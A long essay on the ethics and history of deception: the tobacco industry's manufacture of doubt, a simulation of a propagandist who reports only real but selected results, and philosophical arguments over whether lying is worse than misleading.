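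However, a company with enough money can make it true that experts disagree, by funding enough sceptical scientists. The public is then mistaken about why they disagree. People normally take a dispute among experts as a sign that the evidence is mixed, but if a company chose and paid the dissenters for their opinions, the dispute is a poor guide to the evidence. The company deceives the public if it deliberately presents such a dispute as an ordinary one.

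A company can use the word "proof" to mislead people without funding anyone. In the 1950s nobody could trace every step by which smoke produces a tumour, so a company could truthfully say there was no proof, if by proof it meant a complete account of the mechanism. Most smokers would have taken this to mean there was no good evidence. This is paltering, and it is hard to detect because the hearer doesn't know what standard of proof the speaker has in mind.

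Deception is harder to show when people form no belief about the evidence. A smoker who has heard that cigarettes cause cancer might then notice headlines blaming air pollution, viruses and asbestos. He couldn't say what most experts think, but he is less sure than he was that cigarettes cause cancer, perhaps 60% confident instead of 90%. It seems better to say that the headlines confused him without deceiving him. If his new level of confidence counted as a false belief because the evidence supports a higher one, then anybody who was slightly too cautious about anything would have a false belief. A campaign can therefore deceive some of its audience and merely confuse the rest, with the same material and for the same purpose.

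### The tobacco industry's campaign

The best-documented example began in the early 1950s. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, retell it from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* published "Cancer by the Carton", and the following year researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed tumours. In December 1953 the heads of the big American tobacco companies agreed with the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton to respond by setting up a body to fund and promote the companies' own research.

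The Tobacco Industry Research Committee opened in 1954 under a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little. Officially it supported research on tobacco and health, but according to Oreskes and Conway, it mainly found, funded and publicised work that conflicted with the growing consensus that smoking kills. In its first year it sent a pamphlet on the "cigarette controversy" to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

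Some of the research the tobacco industry supported was excellent. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. This did not show that cigarettes were safe, because a disease can have several causes, but the industry could use his findings to suggest that something other than smoking was to blame. It could mislead people with his work even if Hueper himself misled no one. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a *JAMA* study of internal documents, examines how industry lawyers helped choose which projects to fund. Lawyers are better at judging which results would help in court than which experiments would reveal most about cancer.

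By the late 1960s the industry's advisers were describing the strategy openly among themselves. In 1968 a Hill and Knowlton executive recommended headlines that stressed "Controversy! Contradiction! Other Factors! Unknowns!", according to ColdType (2017). A Brown & Williamson memo from the following year reads "Doubt is our product" and describes doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind.

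The memo is slightly weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It discussed putting defensive text into cigarette advertisements, as SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* explains. Its author added that a public controversy would give the company a chance to present "the real facts" about smoking. So the memo shows that its author wanted to create doubt, but not that the author thought the doubt was unjustified.

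The historian Richard Kluger describes a November 1961 memo in which a senior scientist told Philip Morris that its laboratory had confirmed at least traces of 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke. In 1964, the US Surgeon General's report officially linked smoking to cancer. Philip Morris's president, George Weissman, called the report a "propaganda blast" in a confidential memo quoted in SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking*. He also wanted to give smokers a "psychological crutch" to help them justify continuing to smoke. Many smokers would have welcomed one because they had their own reasons not to want an answer.

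The industry also told plain falsehoods. In 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organisations under civil racketeering laws. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had defrauded the public for decades about the health risks of smoking. Fraud can consist of half-truths, so the ruling alone does not show that anyone lied. But according to Clear The Air's summary, she also found that the companies falsely denied controlling the nicotine in cigarettes to keep smokers addicted. That denial was about their own conduct, so scientific uncertainty cannot explain it.

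An appeals court upheld Kessler's finding of liability in 2009. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* reports that the court rejected the companies' free-expression argument, holding that the First Amendment does not protect deliberately false or misleading statements. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she imposed only minor sanctions and complained that an earlier appeals ruling had limited what she could do.

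The 1969 memo became public in 1979. The journalist Georgina Kenyon (2016) writes that it prompted Robert Proctor, a historian of science at Stanford, to study how tobacco firms had spread confusion. Proctor helped establish agnotology, the study of how ignorance is produced. Historians had usually treated ignorance as a lack of knowledge that research had yet to remedy, but he was interested in people who worked to maintain it.

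In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), Proctor describes a change in the industry's defence. Companies began telling courts that everyone had always known smoking was harmful, although nobody had proof, so a smoker who developed lung cancer had only himself to blame. This defence relies on "deceive" being a success verb, because a company cannot have deceived people who already knew the truth. But a person can have heard that smoking is dangerous and still think that scientists disagree about it, and the industry had spent years trying to produce that combination.

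### The same tactics in other industries

David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the US workplace safety agency, adapted the memo's phrase for the title of *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008). The book describes similar campaigns over asbestos, lead and other industrial hazards. In *The Science of Spin* (2021), Goldberg and Vandenberg compared the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the makers of the weedkiller atrazine, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed climate science. They counted 28 tactics, five of which every group had used. They chose cases that were already notorious, so the comparison cannot show how common such campaigns are.

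An industry can also shape results through its choice of methods. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, discuss studies of bisphenol A, a chemical whose harmful effects seem to come from its similarity to oestrogen. In one review, 90% of the government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harm, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry's researchers had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Such an experiment would probably have found no harm whether or not low doses were harmful.

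Weatherall and colleagues describe a more discreet approach, which Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call industrial selection. Scientists often choose different methods for their own reasons, and a company can fund those whose methods happen to suit it. For example, some researchers tested a class of heart drugs by measuring irregular heartbeats and found that the drugs reduced them. Researchers who counted deaths later found that the drugs were killing patients. The industry had funded the research on heartbeats. Even if the researchers it funded were entirely honest, the money let them publish more and train more students.

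### A propagandist who reports only real results

Oreskes and Conway struggled to show how much the tobacco campaign delayed regulation, because smoking was popular and the industry also gave money to politicians. Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a computer model in which they could add or remove a propagandist and keep everything else the same.

In the model, scientists choose between two actions, such as medical treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each starts with a random level of confidence in B. In every round, those who favour B test it a fixed number of times, and scientists share their results with the colleagues they are connected to. They all then revise their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating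 a probability on new evidence.

Policymakers do no tests. They start out sceptical about B, hear from some of the scientists, and revise their opinions in the same way. The propagandist sees all the scientists' results and shows the policymakers only those that make B look worse than A. He invents no results and doesn't influence the scientists. In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain that B was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse.

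Suppose, for example, that B works 60% of the time, and a policymaker is trying to tell whether the rate is 60% or 40%. About 17% of honest ten-trial studies will show four successes or fewer, so twenty studies will give the propagandist about three that are accurate but misleading. Each success multiplies the odds that the rate is 60% by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. An average study has two more successes than failures, but the three or so misleading studies together have about 9.4 more failures than successes. A policymaker who hears directly from four of the twenty scientists gets eight surplus successes in an average round, too few to outweigh the propagandist, but one who hears from five gets ten and will slowly move towards the truth.

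Small studies help the propagandist most. The following table uses the same assumptions and divides 200 trials into studies of different sizes. On average, the 200 trials contain 40 more successes than failures.

| Trials in each study | Number of studies | Misleading studies expected | Surplus failures the propagandist can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.3 | 9.4 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

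The propagandist can outweigh even the scientists' complete results when each study has a single trial, but when each has 50, he has something to report only once every four or five rounds. These figures come from the main version of the model, in which policymakers count a result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues found the same general pattern without the double counting, although the propagandist was weaker.

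They also tested a propagandist who runs his own experiments and publishes only the results that suit him. He too should keep his studies small. With enough money for 1,000 trials, he could run 1,000 one-trial studies of a treatment that works 60% of the time and publish the 400 or so failures. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour the treatment and leave him with nothing to publish. But reporting other people's results is cheaper and less likely to attract suspicion, and in the tests it was often more effective when the scientific community was large and the question was difficult.

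Policymakers were easiest to mislead when they heard from few scientists and when the two treatments were almost equally good. Adding more scientists did not generally protect policymakers from selective reporting if they still listened to the same number, because the extra scientists also produced misleading results that the propagandist could report. A long scientific debate could also make things worse, because each extra round gives the propagandist more material while he is winning. Earlier models had suggested that scientists benefit from taking their time, since a community that agrees quickly may settle on the wrong theory.

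A journalist who means no harm can have a similar effect by giving both sides equal coverage. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their simulations with a journalist who reports one result on each side in every round, repeating an old result if there is no new one. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported two results at random. Balanced reporting never made their beliefs more accurate than random reporting did.

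Weatherall and colleagues describe their policymakers as updating rationally, but these policymakers take the propagandist's reports at face value. As with the earlier coin tosses, they would draw different conclusions if they allowed for how he chooses which results to report. If B worked only 40% of the time, about 13 of the 20 ten-trial studies would show four successes or fewer. A policymaker who knew there were 20 studies and that the propagandist reported every bad one should find three bad results reassuring. The propagandist relies on his audience not knowing how many studies there are, which is a good reason to make researchers register their trials in advance. Weatherall and colleagues recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones.

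The model shows that selective reporting can work, but its authors accept that it can't prove this happened with tobacco. The outcome also differs, since policymakers in the model often end up confidently wrong. The tobacco industry could be satisfied with much less, because a sceptical policymaker who merely stays unsure will not ban anything.

### Hiding the answer in a complicated report

Someone who has to disclose all the evidence can still make it hard to follow. In *Complex Disclosure* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin adapted the sort of game they had used to study silence. Senders had to report their private information truthfully but could choose how complex to make the report. For example, a sender who has to reveal the number 2 could give a long sum that comes to 2.

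In theory, making a report complex should not help the sender, because receivers should assume the worst about a complex report, just as they should about silence. In the experiment, however, senders made their reports complex more than half the time, and they profited because receivers systematically misjudged the complex ones.

It isn't clear why the receivers went wrong. Jin and colleagues concluded in an earlier draft that receivers understood that complexity was hiding bad news, but were overconfident about their ability to work out the answer. In the published version, they also allow that receivers may have been naive about why senders used complexity. A warning might help naive readers, but overconfident ones already know that complexity can hide bad news and still trust their own reading of the report, so a rule requiring a simple summary would help them more.

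The seller's 900 unsorted pages work by making the buyer give up, and he then knows that he hasn't found the answer. But if he finishes a difficult flood report and misreads it, he thinks he has found it. Complexity can therefore cause error as well as doubt, even when every figure in the report is correct.

### Telling manufactured doubt from honest dissent

Campaigns like the tobacco industry's succeed partly because dissent is valuable. Most doctors once wrongly believed that stress caused stomach ulcers. A rule that made it easy to dismiss the industry's scientists might also have silenced the researchers who discovered the bacteria responsible.

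Biddle and Leuschner reject motive as an impractical test of whether dissent is harmful. They discuss the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that offered scientists $10,000 for work contradicting a United Nations report on climate change. Scientists often hope for a particular result, and a desire for money or fame can usefully encourage them to try neglected ideas. Dissent from people who care only about money is probably harmful, but outsiders can rarely identify them, and some climate sceptics sincerely believe what they say.

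Biddle and Leuschner instead propose four conditions. Dissent from a hypothesis, such as that a chemical is dangerous, harms the growth of knowledge if all four hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe practical consequences.
2. The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
3. The research protects producers from the costs of a mistake at the public's expense.
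4. The costs to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

The case of the insensitive rats seems to meet all four conditions. The second condition alone is not enough, because bad research is often harmless. If someone wrote a careless paper against Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative, physicists could ignore it, since no powerful industry would gain by publicising it. In climate science, however, think tanks circulate weak research and politicians use it against scientists. In 2005 the Republican congressman Joe Barton wrote to the climatologist Michael Mann demanding his computer code, lists of his funding sources and a detailed history of his research. Mann had to get legal advice and lost research time.

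Barton's letters cited criticisms of Mann's "hockey stick" graph, which shows a steep rise in temperatures in the twentieth century. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick had argued that the graph's shape came from the way Mann's team processed tree-ring data. Biddle and Leuschner regard this criticism as a clear breach of standards, because McIntyre and McKitrick had discarded a real pattern of warming as if it were noise. But in 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council agreed that the team's method could distort the graph's shape, although it found that this had made little difference to the result.

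De Melo-Martín and Intemann raise this sort of difficulty in *The Fight Against Doubt*, arguing that the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, sets out their objections to Biddle and Leuschner. People who disagree about a theory often also disagree about whether someone has followed the rules, so one group treats as evidence what another dismisses as noise. The conditions about who produces the dissent also miss some of the worst cases, because people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, are working against the financial interests of drug companies.

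Biddle and Leuschner can reply that missing AIDS denial does not refute their test, because they offered sufficient conditions, not necessary ones, but the omission does limit the test's use. Miller tries to repair the test by replacing its conditions about producers with a requirement that the risks of error be fairly distributed. He also requires a politically legitimate process and rules out standards of evidence that make an unwelcome result almost impossible. In one of his examples, an industry researcher found that nearly all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified maize died after eight days. In a later experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the maize was safe.

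The rule about evidence is the most useful of these, because we can apply it to an experiment without knowing who is right about the maize. The fairness requirement is harder to apply. AIDS deniers claim that the treatment causes the symptoms, so they think treating patients imposes the unfair risk. Miller answers that we should then rely on the view more likely to rest on knowledge. This seems right, but it won't help a policymaker who hoped to use the test to find out which view that is.

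De Melo-Martín and Intemann also make an objection that would apply even to an accurate test. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), they argue that targeting dissent to protect public policy is "misguided and dangerous". Nash, in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, replies that leaving it alone can be dangerous too, so targeting it will sometimes be the best option. Much depends on what "targeting" means. Publishing a company's unreported results targets its campaign but leaves everyone free to defend its research. Banning the research would also stop people from discovering that some of it was right.

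De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather give the public better reasons to trust scientists. Furman's review of their book, *The Fight against Doubt*, describes their example of Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of racism and turned to dissenting scientists. His policies led to about 330,000 avoidable deaths. Had he trusted the mainstream researchers, the dissenters would probably have had little influence. One of the book's proposals is that scientists be open about their value judgments, but Furman doubts that most people could follow them. Even with something as familiar as a consumer price index, people need some knowledge of economics to see that choosing how to weight different households is a value judgment.

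People can also wrongly suspect others of manufacturing doubt. Michael Siegel had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities when he criticised anti-smoking groups for exaggerating the immediate effects of second-hand smoke on the heart. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, he says that fellow campaigners responded by calling him a traitor, accusing him of taking tobacco money and expelling him from an email discussion list. People can check an accusation about funding, but the answer would not have shown whether the groups had exaggerated.

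## Whether lying is worse than the alternatives

The tobacco companies' campaign harmed far more people than almost any single lie, yet most people think lying is the worst way to work against the truth. They also think misleading someone is worse than saying nothing. According to *From Lying to Perjury*, people have for centuries treated implying a falsehood as a lesser offence than lying, in court and elsewhere. The theologian Athanasius relied on the distinction when his persecutors met him rowing on a river. They did not recognise him and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied "Not far away" and rowed on.

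Philosophers who defend the common view think that if the motive, the stakes and the false belief are the same, there is one more reason not to lie than not to mislead. They can still accept that some lies are better than some misleading truths. For example, lying to protect a surprise party is better than misleading someone about an ingredient that could kill him. But on their view, a seller who wants a buyer to overpay for a house with a wet cellar does something slightly worse if she says "it never floods" than if she says "it was dry all summer". It is difficult to identify the extra reason not to lie.

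### Is the hearer partly to blame?

One argument that misleading is less blameworthy than lying has three premises. The first is that a misled hearer draws the false conclusion himself, whereas a liar's victim only has to believe what he is told. The second is that rational people are responsible for the inferences they draw, and the third is that a deceiver is less to blame if the victim shares the responsibility. Jonathan Adler set out the reasoning behind the first two premises in 1997 as an interpretation of Kant, and several philosophers have endorsed versions of the argument.

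The first premise exaggerates the difference. Berstler (2019) points out in *What's the Good of Language?* that a liar's victim also has to interpret what he hears, if only to work out whose cake "your cake" refers to. A misled hearer has to interpret more, but he does so correctly. The buyer is right that the seller means him to think the cellar is dry, and his only mistake is to trust her. Berstler compares this to a player who writes one false message on paper and hides another in a word search. The second message takes longer to read, but the partner who finds it is no more responsible for believing it.

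The third premise is false even where the victim has been careless. *You shall not lie nor mislead (unless it is a need)* (Huete Rodríguez, 2023) quotes Saul's counterexample of a man who walks through a dangerous area at night with money hanging out of his pocket. He may bear some responsibility for being mugged, but the mugger is as guilty as one who robs a careful man in daylight. Berstler adds the case of a builder who puts up warning signs around a dangerous site. She is normally not to blame if someone ignores them and breaks a leg, but she is to blame if she puts them up to lure in a contrary neighbour who she knows will do the opposite of what he is told. A misleader is like this second builder because she is counting on her victim's inference.

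Adler's own defence of the common view began with the claim that people sometimes have a legitimate need to deceive, for example to protect their privacy or to be tactful. He argued that conversation therefore has a norm that demands more truthfulness in what we say than in what we otherwise convey, and that this norm acquires moral force. Saul replied that a legitimate need should excuse deception by either method, just as the threat justifies violence in self-defence, rather than the kind of blow the defender chose.

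This reply is persuasive when everyone agrees that the need is legitimate, but people often disagree about that. Webber (2013) argues in *Liar!* that a community can discourage deception without first agreeing on when to allow it, by responding more severely to some methods than to others.

### Trust in what people assert

Alan Strudler argues that lying betrays more trust than misleading by implication does. A hearer who accepts something the speaker implied can still question it without ending a conversation based on trust, but he can't if he accepts her assertion. Accepting an assertion gives her more control over what he believes, so she wrongs him more by abusing it. Webber objects that Strudler hasn't explained why questioning an assertion should be more destructive than questioning an implication.

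Webber argues that we can trust what a person asserts without trusting what she implies, but not the other way round. To rely on what she implies, we have to assume that she is cooperating, and a cooperative speaker doesn't assert what she disbelieves. So someone caught lying loses credibility for both what she asserts and what she implies, while someone caught misleading loses it only for what she implies, and we can still learn from her by asking a direct question. Since people need one another as sources of information, Webber concludes that a community has good reason to condemn lying more strongly than misleading.

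Webber's example is a British television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former home secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times in under two minutes. Howard never said yes or no. Webber thinks Howard was trying to imply that the answer was not "yes" without saying "no", and that his refusal to lie arguably made his assertions more credible. Similarly, if the boy who cried wolf had only hinted at wolves, the villagers might still have believed him when he finally said there was one.

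Webber extends the argument to bullshit, and so rejects Frankfurt's claim that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lying. If someone asserts things that she neither believes nor disbelieves, we can no longer assume that she believes what she says, but we can still assume that she doesn't think it false. Webber therefore ranks bullshit as worse than misleading but not as bad as lying. However, that second assumption seems to help a house buyer very little if the estate agent describing the cellar has never looked at it.

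The argument about credibility depends on how people respond when they catch someone misleading them. Huete Rodríguez suggests that they may decide the person is dishonest and stop trusting her assertions too. The negotiation experiments by Rogers and colleagues give this some support, since sellers were about as reluctant to deal again with a buyer who had paltered as with one who had lied. But Webber's argument requires that people would still believe a palterer's direct answer to a direct question, and nobody asked the sellers whether they would.

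Berstler doubts that one person's credibility matters much to a large community. It may matter if that person is the only witness to an event or one of a few experts, but most of what any one liar knows is available elsewhere. This seems to underestimate how much we depend on particular people. A house buyer needs information from the owner in particular, and in ordinary life we rely on people for most of what we want to know about them and their affairs.

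Webber's conclusion is also more modest than it first appears. In a comment published with Ordinary Philosophy's *On Jonathan Webber's Discussion on Deception With Words* (2015), he said he meant that we ought to have the attitude that lying would be worse than misleading in any given case, not that it generally is worse. This avoids the objection that a successful deception damages nobody's credibility because nobody finds out. But an attitude can be useful without being accurate. Parents may have good reason to teach their children that all wild mushrooms are dangerous, although many are not.

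Lisa Herzog defends the common view in a similar way. She argues that people find it easier to behave well when those around them do, and so have a responsibility not to weaken social norms that support good behaviour. A norm against lying is clearer than one against misleading, because it is often hard to tell whether a misleading remark was intentional. Someone who has to either lie or mislead should therefore mislead, since that breaks the vaguer norm. Huete Rodríguez replies that most lies go unnoticed and so cannot set a bad example. She also doubts that there are two separate norms, since people who tell a child not to lie probably mean that he should be honest. Herzog could accept that undetected lies don't damage the norm, but then her argument gives a careful liar no reason to mislead instead.

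### Whether lying abuses language itself

Seana Shiffrin argues in *Speech Matters* (2014) that we need to know what others think to cooperate with them, understand what we owe them and develop as moral agents. Because we cannot see into one another's minds, only sincere speech can convey our thoughts precisely and with authority. A liar presents as her belief something she does not believe, and so treats the one reliable means of sharing thoughts as if it were available for any purpose. A seller who misleads a buyer by saying "it was dry all summer" does not do this, because the buyer still learns something the seller really thinks.

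On Shiffrin's account, a lie can be wrong even if it deceives nobody, which explains what is wrong with the student's false denial to the dean. She also thinks that some situations, such as facing the murderer at the door, justifiably suspend the presumption that people are speaking truthfully, and that saying something false to him is then not a lie.

Berstler makes two objections to the idea that lying degrades assertion. The first is that people lie to one another all the time, and assertion seems to survive. The second is that if lying degraded assertion, misleading would presumably degrade implicature in the same way, so there would be no difference between them. Shiffrin can answer the first by saying that she is criticising how the liar treats the practice, not predicting its collapse. A tourist who carves his name on an ancient wall treats it badly even if the wall survives. The second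 is harder to answer, because people also share their thoughts through hints, tact and understatement. Shiffrin needs to show that assertion matters more than implicature, perhaps by borrowing Webber's point that implicature depends on assertion.

Berstler's own argument is about fairness. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Berstler holds that words have their meanings partly because of two conventions. Speakers assert a sentence only if they believe what it means (Truthfulness), and hearers believe what speakers assert unless they have a reason not to (Trust). "The cellar is dry" means what it does partly because English speakers mostly use it when they think a cellar is dry. No such convention covers what "it was dry all summer" implies about the winter, because the same words would imply something different in another conversation.

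The moral premise is a principle of fair play, adapted from H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls. When people restrain themselves by following the rules of a just practice that benefits everyone, others who benefit should follow them too. Suppose a university department's members take turns bringing snacks to a weekly tea. Someone who always eats and never brings anything acts unfairly, even though the tea will continue without his contribution. A liar similarly benefits from the meanings that other people's truthfulness maintains, without doing her share. A misleader says only what she believes, so she doesn't break this rule, though she may wrong her victim in other ways.

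Berstler argues that the principle of fair play applies to language because truthfulness is cooperative, beneficial, sufficiently just, and voluntary. The last claim is the least convincing. Nobody has to go to the departmental tea. Berstler suggests that we could also opt out of language, by no longer speaking or interpreting what others say, but that is not much of a choice. However, Berstler notes that many political philosophers apply the principle to goods such as clean air and national security, which people can't easily stop enjoying either.

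A critic might say that the misleader is also a free rider, since she relies on other people's willingness to cooperate in conversation. But the liar relies on that too, so if misleading breaks one fair rule and lying breaks two, lying is still worse. Emanuel Viebahn raises objections that this reply does not meet. The choice between lying and misleading seems to matter more to the person addressed than to other speakers of the language, whereas Berstler thinks the liar wrongs them all. Berstler's account also appears to miss lies told in metaphors. A gardener with a terrible crop who says "I've got tomatoes coming out of my ears" seems to be lying, even though no convention of literal truthfulness covers his words.

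Even if Berstler is right, the extra wrong of lying is small. Berstler calls an unfair assertion a "light" wrong compared with taking a life. The seller's unfairness to other English speakers is also trivial compared with the £30,000 she hopes to take from the buyer.

### Two Kantian duties

Kant condemned lying absolutely but was willing to mislead. In 1794 King Frederick William II ordered him to stop writing about religion, and Kant promised to obey "as Your Majesty's most loyal subject". When the king died in 1797, Kant considered himself free to publish again, and he later explained that he had chosen the phrase so that the promise would end with the king's life.

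On Japa Pallikkathayil's Kantian approach, the duty not to lie is separate from the duty not to deceive. A Kantian can base the duty not to deceive on the victim's freedom. A buyer deceived about the cellar serves the seller's purposes without being able to decide whether to. The duty not to lie concerns how the speaker uses her ability to declare what she thinks. A person can break either duty without breaking the other. The frightened witness lies without trying to deceive the jury, and Kant deceived the king without lying to him.

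*Lying, Deception and Kant* gives an example that seems to require two duties, although the paper uses it to argue that Kantian ethics cannot distinguish them. A woman fleeing a murderer reaches a crossroads. She drops her handkerchief and leaves footprints on the left-hand road, then carefully takes the right-hand one. Most people think she has done nothing wrong. She intends to deceive the murderer, just as she would by sending him a false message, but the trail, unlike an assertion, does not commit her to the truth of what it suggests.

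The two duties support the common view only if we add that breaking both is worse than breaking one. An ordinary liar breaks both, while a misleader breaks only the duty not to deceive. This doesn't rank a bald-faced lie against a misleading truth, since each breaks a different duty. Having two duties also doesn't make either absolute. If the woman at the crossroads meets the murderer and can save herself only by saying "I saw her go left", the duty not to lie would have to be extraordinarily strong to forbid that lie.

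### Saul and Rees

Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading is no better than lying, all else being equal. Except in special contexts, someone who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. A courtroom is one of these contexts, because a witness is responsible only for what she asserts and it is a lawyer's job to ask further questions. Elsewhere, the liar and the misleader have the same aim, use conversation to achieve it and leave the victim with the same false belief.

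Saul also explains why the common view seems right. A person who believes that misleading is better than lying may choose it because she wants to do as little wrong as possible. We admire that motive and mistakenly credit the act. But the same choice can reflect much worse motives. A politician may avoid lying only so that he can later deny having meant what he implied. And someone who answers a murderer with a careful half-truth, when a lie would protect the victim better, seems to care more about her own moral purity than about the victim's life.

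This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that method never matters. We could also admire someone for avoiding an act because the act really is worse. Saul's case therefore depends on the arguments for a moral difference failing, and Berstler's fairness argument has not clearly failed.

Clea Rees goes further in "Better Lie!" (2014), arguing that misleading is generally worse than lying. She thinks hearers are morally and epistemically obliged to assume that others are cooperating, unless they have reason to doubt it. A liar exploits a hearer's trust in what she asserts, while a misleader also exploits his willingness to work out what she implies, so he takes a more active part in his own deception. On her view, the victim's greater contribution makes the misleader's betrayal worse, although it was supposed to excuse her.

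Berstler replies that the victim of a lie also relies on the assumption of cooperation when he decides to believe what he hears. Both deceivers exploit the same trust, but the misleader's victim also relies on it to work out what the speaker means. This is a good answer to the claim that misleading always betrays more trust. But Rees seems right that being misled can feel worse afterwards than being lied to. A buyer who remembers how reasonably he interpreted "it was dry all summer" may feel that the seller made a fool of him, whereas he could hardly have done anything about a plain lie.

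### Pairs of cases with the same aim

In a case Saul made well known, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows he has since been killed. To spare her, the doctor could lie by saying "He's fine", or mislead her without lying by saying "I saw him yesterday and he was fine." The motive and the false belief are the same in both cases. It is hard to think the doctor treats her better by choosing the second sentence.

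Huete Rodríguez reports that Felix Timmermann and Viebahn disagree. They think the doctor should mislead the woman, because this acknowledges her right to the truth even though he withholds it. Huete Rodríguez calls the acknowledgement hypocritical, since the doctor wants her to believe exactly what a lie would make her believe. The criticism seems right, because the woman cannot notice the acknowledgement. Misleading her would be better if it left her a real chance to find out, for example by asking "Have you heard anything today?" But that depends on what the doctor would say next, and if he would answer "no, nothing", he has only postponed the lie.

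Timmermann and Viebahn hold that lying is sometimes worse than misleading, sometimes better and sometimes neither. Unlike a misleader, a liar commits herself to a falsehood, but they think the moral importance of this difference depends on the circumstances.

| Case | The lie | The misleading truth | Timmermann and Viebahn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A painter asks a visitor whether she likes his work. She doesn't, and can't tell whether he wants an honest answer. | "Yes, I like them." | "The composition is great and the brushwork is excellent." | Misleading is better, because he can ask again if he wants the truth. |
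| Frieda is allergic to peanuts and asks George whether he put any in her meal. He wants her to have a stomach ache, and his flatmate has added some for him. | "There are no peanuts in the meal." | "I didn't put any peanuts in." | Neither is better, because both sound like complete answers. |
| A bad but proud cook has made it clear that he wants only compliments, and asks his wife about a salty soup. | "It was delicious!" | "My mother used to cook that soup on Christmas Eve. I loved it." | Lying is better, because a hint of criticism would give him what he doesn't want. |

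The verdict on the cook depends on his wife being right about his wishes. If she is wrong, the lie also takes away his chance to correct her. In these cases, misleading has an advantage over lying when the hearer may want to know more and the remark leaves him a natural way to ask. The advantage comes from the situation rather than from misleading itself, and George's answer shows that a carefully chosen truth can remove it. So "it was dry all summer" is a little better than "it never floods" if the buyer might then ask about the winter and the seller would answer truthfully.

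Berstler discusses a more extreme case, adapted from one of Saul's. Frank is fatally allergic to peanuts, and his partner Miranda wants to murder him. She tells him truthfully that there are no peanuts in his dessert, which she has cooked in peanut oil. Few people think it would have been worse to lie by saying "it's safe to eat". Berstler thinks the lie would have been slightly worse, but that the difference is too small to notice next to murder. The good done by an obviously kind deception may hide the difference in the same way.

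This may be true, but it makes the dispute hard to settle with examples. If we can't see the difference when the stakes are high, and people disagree about it when the stakes are low, we can't easily tell a very small difference from none. In practice it doesn't matter much which it is, because a reason too slight to affect our judgment of Miranda should rarely determine whether a doctor lies to a dying woman.

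### Comparing lies with silence, ignorance, obstruction and doubt

All these philosophers compare lying with misleading because the two can be so alike. The other ways of working against the truth differ in whom they affect and how easily a victim can recover.

| What someone does | Who is wronged | How many people it can affect | Whether the victim can discover and correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
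| Lies | The hearer and, if Berstler is right, everyone who shares the language | Few in private; many in public | He has no reason to ask, but he has a definite claim to check. |
| Misleads | The hearer | Few in private; many in public | A direct question may expose it, but the speaker can deny what she implied. |
| Keeps quiet | Anyone entitled to be told | Usually few | He can ask, if he realises that there is something to ask about. |
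| Chooses not to know | Those who rely on her to know | Everyone who depends on her | Even an honest answer from her won't help, so someone else has to investigate. |
| Obstructs an inquiry | The inquirers and those who depend on them | Everyone who would have used the findings | Often, if they notice and the evidence survives. |
| Manufactures doubt | The audience, and researchers whose findings lose influence | Sometimes millions | With difficulty, because a correction can look like one more side of the dispute. |

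Silence is usually the least bad of these because it leaves the hearer no worse off than if the silent person had not been there, and because nobody can tell everyone everything. But this doesn't hold when someone has a duty to speak. A doctor who deliberately says nothing about a shadow on a patient's X-ray does something worse than a stranger who falsely tells the patient that he looks well.

Misleading is not always easier to discover than lying, either. Webber thinks we can expose a misleader with a direct question, but the blogger at Ordinary Philosophy argues that a blatant lie is easier to identify and check, because an indirect deception may not look like a claim. But Huete Rodríguez points out in her reply to Herzog that a practised liar can invent enough detail to avoid suspicion. They may be talking about different stages of a deception. Before the victim suspects anything, he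 is unlikely to discover either a lie or a misleading remark. Once he is suspicious, a written statement that the cellar has never flooded is much easier to use against the seller than a remark about the summer.

One act can be morally worse than another and still do far less damage. Suppose the seller's lie makes one buyer overpay by £30,000. A developer with 400 houses on the same wet ground commissions reports that make the flood risk look disputed, but says nothing false to anyone. The buyers think flooding is as likely as not, so each overpays by £15,000. Together they overpay by £6 million, 200 times as much as the buyer who was lied to. Lying may still be the act people should feel worse about resorting to, everything else being equal, but a regulator choosing which of the two to prevent should choose the reports.

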